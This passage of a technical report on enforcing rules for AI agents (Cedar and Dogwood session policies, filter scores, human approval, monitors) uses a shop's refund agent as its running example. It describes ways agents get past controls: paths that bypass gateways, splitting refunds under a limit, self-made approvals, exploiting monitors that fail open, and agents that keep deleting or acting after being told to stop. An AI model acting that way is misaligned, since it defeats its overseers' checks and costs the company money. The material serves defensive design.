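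The shop could fix this with an interceptor, a small program that runs before the Cedar check and adds facts to the request, such as the real date and owner from the order database. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) describes running the interceptor before the check as fundamental to the design. The guarantee would then also depend on the interceptor's code.

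Finally, the rule must match what the company intends. AWS's analysis can find a rule that permits everything or can never apply, but it can't detect that an administrator typed 5000 instead of 500. Even a correctly entered limit on each refund may not be enough, because an agent could split the $740 into two refunds of $370. Preventing that requires a session rule, which also considers the agent's earlier calls.

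### Which actions runtime controls inspect

In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) examined how much of an agent's activity passes through the points where companies put their controls. They listed 15 paths by which an agent can act, such as calling a tool over the web, starting another program or opening its own network connection. They worked out which of these paths each of eight arrangements of controls would check.

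| Where the control sits | Paths always checked | What it can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway for tools called over the web | 1 of 15 | The full tool request |
| Gateway that also handles local tools, with other network traffic blocked | 3 of 15 | The full tool request |
| Permission settings in the software that runs the agent | 5 of 15 | Tool name, inputs and session |
| The operating system's kernel, its innermost part | 13 of 15 | File names, network addresses and processes |

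A plain gateway may check three more paths, depending on how a company sets it up. Five paths bypass every control outside the kernel, even when those controls are combined. For example, a tool can write a file directly from inside the agent's own process, leave a program running in the background, or hand a job to the computer's scheduler. A kernel control could catch most of these, but it can't apply the $500 rule because it has no information about which customer or refund an operation belongs to.

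The researchers ran a fixed set of 15 actions and compared each control's records with an independent record of kernel activity. They replayed the actions without a language model so that every run was the same. With both a gateway and the agent software's own permission settings, the controls checked all seven tool calls. The other eight actions, which included direct network connections and access to credentials, took effect without a check.

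ActPlane, the kernel control tested, checked fewer actions than its position would allow. It checked seven and missed eight, including every tool call. A buyer therefore needs to know which actions a product actually checks, because its position shows only which ones it could check.

These results cover four of the 15 paths. The researchers derived the rest by analysis, partly in discussion with AI models. They tested Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit as a gateway but didn't test AgentCore. They measured only whether a control examined an action, not whether it made the right decision.

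The share of actions a gateway misses depends on which paths the agent can use, so "1 of 15" doesn't mean that it misses 14 of every 15. If all of the shop agent's tools are web services behind the gateway, and the agent can't run code or open other connections, the path through the gateway may be the only one it has. An agent that writes and runs programs has many more. In the experiments, blocking direct network connections stopped the two actions that used them, so the shop could get better coverage by closing the other paths to its refund system.

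### LEANGUARD's test with five models

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, measured how often agents make forbidden calls and what happens when software stops them. They wrote the rules in Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. Their decision is stricter than Cedar's:

allow = (at least one permit applies) and (every relevant requirement holds) and (no forbid applies) and (no error occurs)

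The system refuses a tool call if an error occurs during the check, so a missing fact can't silently disable a prohibition. It looks up facts in the company's database instead of relying on the model for them. There is a proof that the program's decisions always match the formal meaning of the rules, but not that the rules match the company's policy. A language model drafted the 45 rules from written policies, and people corrected them.

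The main test used τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents help simulated customers of a shop, an airline and a telephone company. Five Qwen models, ranging from 0.8 billion to 27 billion parameters, each attempted 278 tasks with and without the guard.

Without the guard, the agents carried out at least 33 forbidden calls that changed something, in 28 of 1,390 conversations (2%). The number may be higher, because the researchers couldn't check afterwards whether customers had consented. With the guard, the agents carried out none. The design guaranteed this result, because the guard runs only calls that its rules allow and the researchers used the same rules to count violations.

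The results were less clear on a second measure, in which a language model judged whether the agents had broken the original written policies. It flagged 9.7% of conversations without the guard and 5.6% with it. Some of the remaining flags were wrong because the judging model lacked facts that the guard had. Others involved requirements that nobody had turned into a rule, such as not transferring customers to a person too early. In a few cases, the guard had relied on incorrect evidence of a customer's consent.

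The guard stopped 1,702 calls over two sets of runs, but not all of them would have caused harm. In 534 of them, the agent tried to use a tool that wasn't available to it, mostly one on the customer's own phone, and the call would generally have failed anyway.

Protecting against prompt injection interfered much more with legitimate work. On DTap, another benchmark, the share of direct attacks that succeeded fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the agents could only read data in this test, and their success at legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. In telecom tasks, which rarely required changing records, legitimate success stayed at about 75% while successful direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. These results support read-only access for agents that only answer questions, but they don't show how well the guard would protect an agent that has to issue refunds.

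In the 289 attacks that still succeeded, the guard allowed no tool call that changed anything. The harm was in the agent's replies, which contained, for example, a false bill amount or an invented company policy.

### What to tell the agent after a refusal

When no rule permits a call, AgentCore denies it, and AWS shows the gateway returning an error that the policy didn't allow the call and that no policy applies. The error doesn't include the $500 limit or the fact that an employee could approve the refund, so the model might try the same call again or tell the customer that her money is on its way.

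Sankar and colleagues tested whether a more informative message helps the agent. In one set of runs, the agent learned only that its call hadn't run. In another, it also received the name of the broken rule and a hint about what to do, such as asking the customer for confirmation. The table combines the results for all five models on τ²-bench.

| | No guard | Refusal only | Refusal with reason and hint |
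|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Blocked calls | – | 983 | 719 |
| Denied actions later completed properly | – | 34 of 620 (5.5%) | 48 of 526 (9.1%) |

The hints clearly reduced repeated attempts, but their effect on completed tasks is less certain. Four of the five models completed more tasks with hints, but the largest completed fewer, and the overall gain of two percentage points could be due to chance. In most of the tasks that the largest model solved only without hints, it received no refusals in the run with hints, so the hints can't have caused those failures.

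When the agent received hints, average completion was 1.8 points lower than with no guard, a difference that could be due to chance. The loss was larger in the shop tasks, where completion fell from 73.9% to 66.0%, while the airline and telecom results improved slightly. One shop rule was stricter than the benchmark's own policy and stopped 158 calls, which may explain part of the loss. A retailer should measure the effect on completion in its own tasks before relying on the average. All five models are small and from one family, so a larger commercial model might break fewer rules or recover from refusals more often.

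A detailed refusal has risks too. Toyoda and colleagues cite research on an attack that extracts information from a system's refusals. An agent that learns the exact limit might also try to help the customer by splitting the refund into amounts below it. The shop could instead tell the agent that the refund has not gone through and needs an employee's approval, and explain how to pass on the request. The agent could then give the customer accurate information.

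LEANGUARD can also search for a corrected call by itself. It tries up to 32 small changes to a refused call and returns the first version it can prove the rules allow. Of the 252 refusals caused by a wrong input, it found a correction for 88, typically in two milliseconds. Most of these corrections redirected a refund to the customer's original payment method.

The researchers ran this search only on recorded conversations after the tests ended, so no agent received a correction, and the effect of corrections on task success is unknown. When an agent made the same correction on its own, the task succeeded in 16 of 22 cases, compared with 7 of 66 when it didn't, but the agents that corrected themselves may have had easier tasks or used better models.

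A correction can also satisfy the rules without giving the customer what she wants. Changing $740 to $499 would comply with the shop's limit but leave her $241 short. Sankar and colleagues therefore require a separate definition of which changes preserve the customer's intent, which someone at the company would also have to write correctly.

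## Rules about sequences, running totals and human approval

The shop's Cedar rule checks each refund separately and permits any under $500, so a customer who talks the agent into ten refunds of $490 gets $4,900 without an employee's approval. Lowering the limit to $100 would slow the customer down, but employees would then have to approve many more ordinary refunds.

Calls to different tools can also add up to a breach. An agent may need to look up confidential customer records and send emails. If a planted instruction makes it email a record to an outside address, a separate check of each call allows both the lookup and the email. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* gives the example of an agent that overruns the budget by placing a series of orders, each below the approval threshold. A session rule can catch such patterns because it takes earlier calls into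 account.

### Events and time windows in Dogwood

AWS released Dogwood, an open-source language for session rules, in late July 2026, and AgentCore supports it. Dogwood extends Cedar. Every valid Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy, according to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026), so the shop can keep its existing rule.

AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* lists three kinds of event in a session's history. AgentCore records a request when it authorizes a call, a response when the tool returns successfully, and an error when a rule denies the call or the tool fails. Each event includes the call's inputs, and a response also includes the tool's outputs. A session rule searches for events within a time window, such as the past hour, using four main operators:

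| Operator | What it tests | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| formerly | Whether a matching event happened in the window | An employee approved this refund in the past hour |
| since | Whether a condition has held ever since an earlier event | No refund has gone out since the approval |
| count | How many matching events happened | No more than three refunds in five minutes |
| sum | The total of an input across matching events | Refunds total less than $2,000 |

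### Two session rules for refunds

The shop's first session rule permits a refund of $500 or more if an employee has approved the same order and the same amount within the past hour:

```
permit(
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"ShopTools___issue_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"arn:aws:...:gateway/shop"
)
when temporal {
  formerly within 1h
  AgentCore::Action::"ShopTools___approve_refund"::response{
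    eventResource: resource,
    input.order: context.input.order,
    input.amount: context.input.amount,
    output.approved: true
  }
}
when { context.input.amount >= 500 };
```

Here approve_refund is a tool that sends the agent's request to an employee and returns their answer. The fields that begin with "context" describe the refund the agent wants to make now, and the rule compares them with the recorded approval. The shop also needs a plain permit rule for approve_refund. Otherwise the gateway would deny every request for approval, and the history would never contain an approval.

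The second rule forbids any refund that would bring the session's total to $2,000 or more:

```
forbid(
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"ShopTools___issue_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"arn:aws:...:gateway/shop"
)
when temporal {
  exists (total: Long).
    (sum paid for (paid: Long), (t: Timepoint).
      where (formerly within 24h (
        AgentCore::Action::"ShopTools___issue_refund"::request{
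          eventResource: resource,
          input.amount: paid
        } && tp(t)))) == total
    && total >= 2000
};
```

The sum includes the refund under review. The time point t distinguishes two refunds of $490, so both count toward the sum. Because this is a forbid rule, an employee can't override it by giving approval, and she would have to issue a refund of $2,000 or more herself.

The table follows one session under both rules and the older rule for refunds below $500.

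| Time | The agent's call | Total if it goes through | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Refund $490 on order 101 | $490 | Allow | Below $500 |
| 10:02 | Refund $740 on order 102 | $1,230 | Deny | No approval |
| 10:03 | Request approval for $740 on order 102 | – | Allow | An employee agrees at 10:09 |
| 10:10 | Refund $740 on order 102 | $1,230 | Allow | Matching approval |
| 10:11 | Refund $740 on order 103 | $1,970 | Deny | The approval is for order 102 |
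| 10:12 | Refund $740 on order 102 again | $1,970 | Allow | The approval still matches |
| 10:15 | Refund $490 on order 104 | $2,460 | Deny | Over the cap |

The two refunds denied at 10:02 and 10:11 don't count towards the total, because AgentCore records them as errors. At 10:12, however, the agent pays out $740 a second time on the strength of one approval. The shop can prevent this by replacing "formerly" with "since":

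```
when temporal {
  !AgentCore::Action::"ShopTools___issue_refund"::response{
    eventResource: resource,
    input.order: context.input.order
  }
  since within 1h
  AgentCore::Action::"ShopTools___approve_refund"::response{
    eventResource: resource,
    input.order: context.input.order,
    input.amount: context.input.amount,
    output.approved: true
  }
}
```

The exclamation mark means "not", so the condition requires a matching approval in the past hour and no completed refund on that order since then. It can still let a duplicate refund through if the agent sends two refund calls in quick succession, because the first may not have finished when the gateway checks the second. The refund tool should therefore also reject a second refund for the same order.

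Running totals have the same timing problem. InfoQ recounts an AWS example in which an agent sends three $2,000 transfers at once under a $5,000 cap. A rule that adds up responses allows all three, because none has finished yet, while a rule that adds up requests denies the third. The smaller drawback of adding up requests is that a refund that fails in the payment system still counts toward the cap.

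### Mistakes in a published example

AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* lists seven requirements for a bank's trading agent, but several of the rules don't work as described. One requirement is that a human adviser must approve trades above $25,000, and another is that the agent must have looked up the price recently. The post writes each as a separate permit rule. Because one permit is enough to allow a call, a recent price lookup would let through a $30,000 trade that nobody had approved. At least one of the two should have been a forbid rule.

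Another rule is supposed to cap a session's trades at $60,000, but it adds up amounts from price lookups instead of trades. A third is supposed to stop trading after 15 minutes without contact from the adviser, but as printed it does the reverse and permits trades unless the adviser has been in contact during that time.

The gateway would apply all these rules consistently. AWS's analysis software can find some errors in Cedar rules, but according to InfoQ it doesn't work on rules with time conditions. A company has to find errors in those rules by running test sequences like the one in the table, preferably including some that the rules should deny. AgentCore's log-only mode also works for session rules.

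### When the count starts again

According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, the software that calls the gateway chooses the session ID, and a new ID starts with an empty history. AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation* recommends a new ID for each conversation. Under the $2,000 cap, a customer could then get four refunds of $490 in one chat, open another chat, and get four more. AWS warns that such a limit won't stop a determined caller who controls the session ID.

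The shop could instead give each customer a fixed ID, so the total covers all of that customer's chats. But time windows last at most 24 hours, so the customer could come back the next day. A monthly cap, or a cap on the agent's total payouts to all customers, is better kept in the refund system's own database.

Changing the rules also resets the totals. When an administrator adds or updates a session rule, AWS ends all of the policy engine's active sessions that use such rules. New sessions start empty, and unused approvals are lost.

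A session rule can have at most three time operators. According to the product documentation, each policy engine can hold 25 session rules, and a call without a session ID fails if the engine has any. The trading example instead mentions 100 rules and says that the gateway creates a session ID if the caller leaves it out. A company should plan on the documented limits.

AgentCore's gateway can also limit how many requests each user makes per second or minute. These rate limits are useful against an agent stuck in a loop, but they don't add up dollar amounts, and ten refunds spread over an afternoon would stay well within them.

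### Rules about combinations of tools

A session rule can protect confidential records by forbidding outside emails once the agent has looked one up. AWS describes a healthcare agent that can't contact external services for the rest of a session after it has read a patient's chart. This rule depends only on the order of the calls, whatever the message contains. If the shop copied it unchanged, its agent couldn't email a customer to confirm a refund after looking up her order. The shop would have to separate confidential lookups from ordinary ones, or exempt emails to the customer's own address. The rule also wouldn't stop the agent from revealing the record in its chat reply, which isn't a tool call.

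Dogwood rules name particular tools, so someone has to revise them when the shop adds a second way to send messages. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) bases its rules on what tools do. For example, a rule can block any workflow in which one tool reads sensitive data and a later one sends data outside. That rule covers a new messaging tool as soon as the system has a record of the tool's capabilities.

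ToolGuardian gathers these facts from a tool's description, its calls to the operating system, trial runs, and its source code if available. The researchers tested it on 16 tools, eight of which were malicious variants with harmless-looking descriptions. Without source code, the rules rejected six of the malicious tools and none of the harmless ones. With source code, they rejected seven malicious tools but also two harmless ones. In both cases, the rules restricted the use of every harmless tool they didn't reject.

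A second test covered 20 scenarios, 12 with a single tool call and eight with several steps. In one, the agent reads records from a database and then updates a project on GitHub, an outside site. The rules allow each tool on its own but block the combination because the records could leave the company. ToolGuardian's logic rules classified all 20 scenarios correctly, as did an ordinary program and a language model, gpt-oss-120b, when given equally complete rules.

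When Ravindran and Deochake removed the rules about combinations from the ordinary program, it still got all the single calls right but wrongly allowed four of the eight workflows. The language model, with most of its explicit rules removed, got 15 of the 20 scenarios right. In this test, writing down the combination rules mattered more than which technique enforced them. The researchers acknowledge that they designed the scenarios alongside the rules, which makes the perfect scores weak evidence about combinations nobody anticipated. The workflows were also short, whereas an agent might read a record in one step and send it out twenty steps later.

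### Approval enforced by software

A builder could tell the agent to ask "Shall I proceed?" before any large refund. The model decides whether to ask, whom to ask and what counts as approval. The shop's agent might ask the customer, who has an obvious reason to agree. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) cites the case of a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. Under the session rule, the gateway denies the $740 refund until the history contains a matching approval, regardless of what the model has written to the customer.

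A rule requiring human approval works only if the model can't create the approval itself. The shop's rule checks the output that its approval tool returns after the employee answers. The rule in AWS's trading example checks for the word "approved" in the approval tool's input, so if the agent can call that tool, the model can fill in the word without asking anyone.

The shop's agent calls the approval tool, which returns the employee's decision, because an approval from her own account on the gateway wouldn't appear in the agent's session. AWS keeps the histories of different authenticated callers separate, even when they use the same session ID.

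The approval should also cover exact inputs. In AWS's example of a share sale, the stock and number of shares must match those approved. The trading example checks neither, so the agent could use an adviser's approval of a $30,000 trade to make a $300,000 one. The shop has to check that every input that changes what the refund does matches the approval. If the refund tool lets the agent choose a bank account, the approval needs to include that account, or the agent could send the approved amount to the wrong person.

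A rule that requires two managers to approve is harder to write. AWS points out that "count" counts events rather than people, so one manager who approves twice would satisfy the rule. The approval tool would have to check that the two approvals came from different people.

If no employee answers the request, the refund stays blocked. A shop with few large refunds may find it simpler to hand the whole case to an employee, who receives the conversation, the order and the agent's proposed refund, and issues the refund herself.

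### What the approver sees

Approval prompts often give people too little information to judge an action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in deployed products show a raw command on a single line. Some show only "Allow this action?", so users have to guess what they are approving. Others explain the risk, or show a plan or the exact changes to a file.

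*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt was uninformative. For instance, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine but can authorize any code inside the script. Because the reports cover only problems, they don't show how often approval works.

For the $740 refund, the employee should see the order, the item, the amount, where the money will go and any earlier refunds to the same customer. The screen should take these facts from the tool call and the order database, not from a summary by the model, which could present the customer's claims as fact or leave out a detail that would have made the employee refuse.

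It also helps to show whether an action can be undone, as *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends. Cancelling an order might be easy to reverse within the hour, while a bank transfer may not be. One interviewee refused several requests, and the agent then carried on by another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it still respected the refusal. In the shop, the refund rule at the gateway would still apply after an employee said no, but the agent might split the refund into smaller amounts until it reached the cap.

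### Approval by habit

People who approve many requests may stop reading them. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for open-source projects. The overall share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1% in the first half of each reviewer's record to 36.8% in the second. Written comments fell by 22% from the earliest tenth of their reviews to the latest tenth. Approval rates for code written by people fell in the same projects over the same months, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about all code.

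The agents may have improved in the meantime, which would justify more approvals. Yu and colleagues can't rule this out because they didn't measure the code's quality directly. They consider habit the more likely explanation because reviewers who began approving more also tended to comment less, but reviewers would also have less to comment on if the code had improved.

Yan measured how often people approved actions that went beyond what the user had asked for. The participants, 113 people who didn't work in software, supervised a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions, seven of which exceeded its task. Those who had to decide on every action approved 96 of the 238 requests that exceeded the task, or 40%. Approval varied widely by action, with 88% approving a call to the airport to confirm a flight but only 21% approving a public post about their trip. Participants probably thought some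 of these approvals through, since a call to the airport is useful even if nobody asked for it.

Fewer prompts did not lead to more careful decisions. Another group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, and approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about. That percentage isn't directly comparable with the first group's, because people who had chosen "never" for a category didn't see prompts for it, and Yan recruited part of this group later. Still, showing a company's approvers fewer requests may not help them catch more bad refunds.

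No published study appears to measure how often employees approve bad requests from enterprise agents. An employee responsible for the shop's money may be more careful than a participant in an 11-minute simulation, or less careful after reviewing 200 refunds in a week. The shop could measure this by occasionally adding test refunds to the queue that break its policy, counting how many its employees approve, and cancelling those before any money moves.

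## Combining filter scores with action rules

An agent that sends email can pick the wrong recipient or write something threatening. An action rule can check the recipient, and a filter can score the text for toxicity. Some platforms run filters on the model's input and output and keep action rules separate. Others let an administrator use a filter's score as a condition in an action rule.

### Filters before and after the model

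MuleSoft's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails Policy* describes the first arrangement. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells a gateway for traffic between applications and language models. The gateway sends the customer's message to Bedrock's filter and passes it to the model only if the filter accepts it. The gateway then sends the model's reply to the filter, and the customer gets an error if the filter rejects it.

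This arrangement can miss what the agent writes into a tool call. For example, an email's text is an input to the email tool and may never appear in the chat reply. AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters* warns that Bedrock's personal data filter doesn't examine tool-call inputs or the results tools return to the model. If the model copies a customer's home address into an email, the filter won't block or mask it. On another gateway, agentgateway, request filters read tool results by default but read tool-call inputs only if the company changes a setting.

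### A filter score inside an action rule

AWS announced the second arrangement for AgentCore on 17 June 2026. According to *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026), the gateway can check the inputs to every tool, agent or model call and the outputs of every permitted action.

Without any change to the agent's code, an administrator can write a rule that names a field, such as the body of an email, and one of three checks. The content check scores categories such as hate and violence. The prompt-attack check looks for attempts to override or extract the model's instructions, and the sensitive-information check looks for details such as phone numbers and passwords. Jinno (2026) explains in *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* that the gateway runs the check on the field to get a score from 0 to 1, which the rule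 compares with a threshold.

The rule can then have one of three effects:

| Effect | When it applies | Possible use in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| permit | Before the tool runs | Allow an email if its score is low |
| forbid | Before the tool runs | Block an email if its score is high |
| suppressOutput | After the tool has run | Withhold an order record that seems to contain a planted instruction |

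If the shop used suppressOutput on its refund tool, the gateway would withhold the confirmation only after the refund had been issued. The agent would receive an error, might interpret it as a failed refund, and could issue another. suppressOutput is safer on tools that only read data, such as the order lookup.

AWS calls the content score a severity score in *Example configurations, results, and scores*, but a confidence score in the rules. AWS explains that a higher score indicates a stronger match to the category, so a text with a violence score of 0.8 isn't necessarily twice as violent as one with 0.4.

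### The shop's email rules

Suppose the shop allows an email only if the recipient is the customer on the order and the text has a low violence score. An interceptor fetches the customer's address from the order database, puts it in a field called customer_email and overwrites anything the model entered there. The shop then needs two rules:

```
permit(
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"ShopTools___send_email",
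  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"arn:aws:...:gateway/shop"
)
when { context.input.to == context.input.customer_email };

forbid(
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"ShopTools___send_email",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"arn:aws:...:gateway/shop"
)
when guardrails {
  BedrockGuardrails::ContentFilter(["VIOLENCE"], [context.input.body])
    ["VIOLENCE"].confidenceScore.greaterThan(decimal("0.2"))
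};
```

The second rule has to be a forbid rule, because two separate permit rules would allow any harmless text to go to a stranger. The shop also shouldn't copy the rest of Jinno's setup, which includes a rule that permits every action through the gateway. That rule was convenient for testing a filter, but here it would allow emails to any address.

The table applies the two rules to four emails. The scores are invented.

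| Email | Right recipient? | Violence score | Decision | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Your $40 refund is on its way" | Yes | 0.01 | Allow | Yes |
| The same text, to a stranger | No | 0.01 | Deny | Yes |
| "We are sorry the kettle nearly killed you" | Yes | 0.35 | Deny | No, a false alarm |
| "Complain again and you will regret it" | Yes | 0.15 | Allow | No, a miss |

Cedar compares the numbers correctly every time, but the last two decisions are wrong because the filter scored an apology too high and a threat too low. AWS calls its sensitive-information filter probabilistic, and a rule that uses such a score can't be more accurate than the score.

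The recipient check is exact, but it covers only one field. In a developer guide, Microsoft gives the example of an email to the right customer with a hidden copy to hacker@evil.com. If the shop's email tool has fields for copies, the rule must check them too.

Personal data is harder to judge because the shop has to know whom it belongs to. The sensitive-information check can detect a phone number in the email, but not whether the number belongs to the recipient or to another customer.

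### The default threshold of 0.2

When Jinno created a rule without choosing a threshold, AWS's command-line tool set it to 0.2. He lists defaults of 0.2 for the content and sensitive-information checks and 0.4 for prompt attacks. AWS's guide to log-only testing doesn't give these defaults, but suggests 0.7 as an example of a reasonable starting point. At that threshold, the apology for the kettle would pass. The evidence for the 0.2 default is Jinno's July 2026 test of a preview version of the tool, so administrators should check the threshold in the generated rule rather than assume it is 0.2.

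AWS advises customers to run the rule in log-only mode for days or weeks and choose a threshold from the scores of their own traffic. A company with labelled examples can calculate precision and recall at each threshold. Without labels, AWS suggests that employees read samples from three score ranges, such as 0 to 0.2, 0.4 to 0.7, and 0.8 to 1. A shop that keeps the threshold at 0.2 should also read texts with scores between 0.2 and 0.4, since the rule would block those too.

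The same text can also get different scores. Jinno sent the same violent Japanese sentence to a model through the gateway four times, and the gateway blocked it three times. He thinks the score probably fluctuated around 0.2. Four attempts are too few to establish a rate, but if each attempt had a 75% chance of being blocked, someone who tried twice would have about a 44% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.75²). A session rule that stops further emails after one or two refusals would limit such retries.

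### How the errors of two filters combine

A company may add a second filter to catch what the first one misses. For example, the large retailer described earlier has an agent that sends 100,000 replies a day, 100 of them toxic. Its filter misses 10% of toxic replies and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. The retailer adds a second filter that misses 20% and wrongly flags 2%, and blocks a reply if either filter flags it.

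If the filters' errors are independent, a miss by one makes a miss by the other no more likely, and the rates combine as follows:

missed by both = 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02

wrongly flagged by at least one = 1 − (0.99 × 0.98) = 0.0298

The combined miss rate is then 2%, and the false-alarm rate is about 3%. But if the second filter also misses every toxic reply that gets past the first, the miss rate stays at 10%. It can't be higher, because the first filter still catches the other 90%.

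| | First filter alone | Both, independent errors | Both, same toxic replies missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic replies caught | 90 | 98 | 90 |
| Harmless replies flagged | 999 | 2,977 | 2,977 |
| Precision | 8.3% | 3.2% | 2.9% |

In the last column, the retailer blocks 1,978 more harmless replies a day but catches no additional toxic ones. If the false alarms also overlap, their combined rate could be as low as 2%.

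Real filters often share weaknesses. In Chua and colleagues' tests, Bedrock Guardrails, Perspective and WildGuard all caught almost none of the harmful texts in Tamil, so combining the three would still leave a company with almost no protection in that language. The retailer can measure the overlap by running both filters on the same toxic examples. If both miss the same six out of 100, the combined miss rate on that set is 6%, even if the formula gives a different figure.

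The retailer could instead block a reply only when both filters flag it. If the filters' errors are independent, false alarms would fall to 0.02%, but misses would rise to 28% (1 − 0.90 × 0.80). Two separate forbid rules on AgentCore can't work this way, because either one is enough to block a call.

This arithmetic does not apply to a toxicity filter paired with a refund limit, because the pair is no more likely to catch the polite $740 refund than the limit alone.

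### Order and delay

If a call must pass every check, the order of the checks affects the delay but not the decision, provided they all see the same text. Suppose checking the recipient takes 1 millisecond and each of two filters takes 200. Running the checks one after another takes 401 milliseconds, while running the two filters at the same time reduces the total to 201. Checking the recipient first also avoids running the filters on emails that the rule would deny anyway. AgentCore may not allow this, because in Jinno's description the gateway obtains the scores before it evaluates the rules.

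The filter should run after the last change to the text. If the shop's software adds the customer's delivery note to an email that has already passed the filter, the note is never scored. Employees should review an email after the filter has scored it, so they don't spend time on messages the filter would block.

Some problems with the order of steps involve more than one tool. The agent refunds the kettle before it sends the confirming email, so if the filter wrongly blocks the email, the customer gets her money back but no explanation. The shop could then send a prewritten confirmation.

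A filter that checks the reply needs the complete text, which conflicts with streaming, where a chat window shows the words as the model produces them. After Jinno added a suppressOutput rule, one model's reply didn't appear for about ten seconds and then arrived almost all at once. In two other setups, the gateway rejected streamed replies. Deleting the rule didn't restore streaming, so Jinno recommends trying such rules on a separate policy engine.

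MuleSoft's gateway, by contrast, passes streamed replies through unchecked, so a developer who turns on streaming to make the shop's chat feel faster would also turn off its output filter.

### When a check fails or takes too long

If a check returns no result, the system can refuse the request (failing closed) or let it through (failing open). MuleSoft's gateway waits five seconds for Bedrock by default and then rejects the request. Customers can set the limit from one to 30 seconds, and can choose to let unchecked requests through rather than reject them. MuleSoft's *A2A v1 Bedrock Guardrails Policy* describes a similar choice for messages between agents.

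AgentCore failed closed in one of Jinno's tests. He wrote a single filter rule for two models, one hosted by Amazon and one by Microsoft. The gateway then denied every request to the Microsoft-hosted model, even harmless ones, with an error that it couldn't evaluate the rule because an attribute was missing. In this respect the gateway is stricter than ordinary Cedar, which skips a forbid rule it can't evaluate. Separate rules for the two models fixed the problem. The test doesn't show what the gateway does in other failures, such as when the filter service is down.

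Copilot Studio fails open by default. In September 2025, Microsoft released a preview feature that lets a company connect its agents to an outside monitor. Each time an agent is about to use a tool, Copilot Studio sends the monitor the following:

- the customer's latest message and the recent conversation
- the results of earlier tool calls
- the proposed tool and its inputs
- the model's stated reason for choosing the tool

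The monitor returns "allow" or "block". If it blocks the call, the agent stops and tells the user. According to Microsoft's *Protect your environment in real-time during agent runtime*, the monitor can be the company's own program, another vendor's product or Microsoft Defender, which also alerts the security team. Because the monitor receives the inputs, it could stop the email with the hidden copy.

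If the monitor doesn't answer within one second, the action proceeds, according to Microsoft's launch post, setup guide and developer guide. The setup guide also describes an "error behavior" setting for late answers and errors. By default the agent carries on, but an administrator can choose to block the request instead. A later note in the same guide repeats that a late answer lets the tool run and doesn't mention the setting. A company that chooses to block should test the setting with a monitor that deliberately waits two seconds.

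The default keeps agents working when the monitor is slow, but it also lets an attacker who can overload the monitor get past it. If a company's agents make 10,000 tool calls a day and the monitor is late for 0.5% of them, the agents would carry out 50 unchecked actions a day. Most would probably be harmless, but they might be riskier than average, since a monitor could take longer on long and complicated conversations, which may also be the riskier ones.

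Product searches do little damage if they go unchecked, but refunds can cost money. Administrators configure the monitor for an environment or a group of environments, so a company could keep its refund agents in a separate environment that blocks actions when the monitor fails.

### Judging what an action does

A monitor that sees a tool call in time still has to determine what the call will do. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) argues that filters built to moderate text are poorly suited to this. One example is "rm -rf /", a command that tries to delete every file on a computer. The paper argues that Llama Guard classifies this command based on the surrounding text, not on whether the deletion can be undone.

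AgentTrust, a program by the independent researcher Yang, checks tool calls before they run. It first rewrites disguised commands, such as an "rm" stored under another name, in plain form. It then applies 170 rules to the command and compares the session's earlier actions with seven dangerous sequences, such as reading a password file, encoding it and sending it to another computer. Users can turn on a language model to judge unclear cases. The verdict is allow, warn, block or review, and an action with a warning still runs.

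In Yang's test on 300 scenarios he had compiled, AgentTrust gave the expected verdict in 95.0% of cases and the expected risk level in 73.7%. On another 630 scenarios, it gave the expected verdict in 96.7% of cases, and in about 93% of those with disguised commands. Yang had patched the rules before getting the second result, and he doesn't present it as a test on unseen cases. The overall figures also count misses and false alarms together. The first test produced 15 wrong verdicts, and allowing 15 destructive commands would be much worse than blocking 15 harmless ones.

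He bases his criticism of text moderators on how they work, and these accuracy figures don't measure how often Llama Guard misjudges a command. The criticism applies best to filters with fixed categories of harmful content. A language model that receives the company's policy and the full tool call could consider the consequences, although it might still misjudge them.

AgentTrust has the opposite gap, because Yang deliberately left toxicity out of its scope. It could stop the shop's agent from deleting the order database, but it wouldn't block an email for being insulting. Its rules mainly cover files, commands and network traffic, so the shop would have to add its own rule for refunds.

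When AgentTrust itself fails, for instance because it can't reach the language model, it returns "review" and holds the action for a person or a second set of rules. If the shop has no night staff and no second set of rules, a refund held at night has to wait until morning.

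## Which rules software can enforce and how they are written

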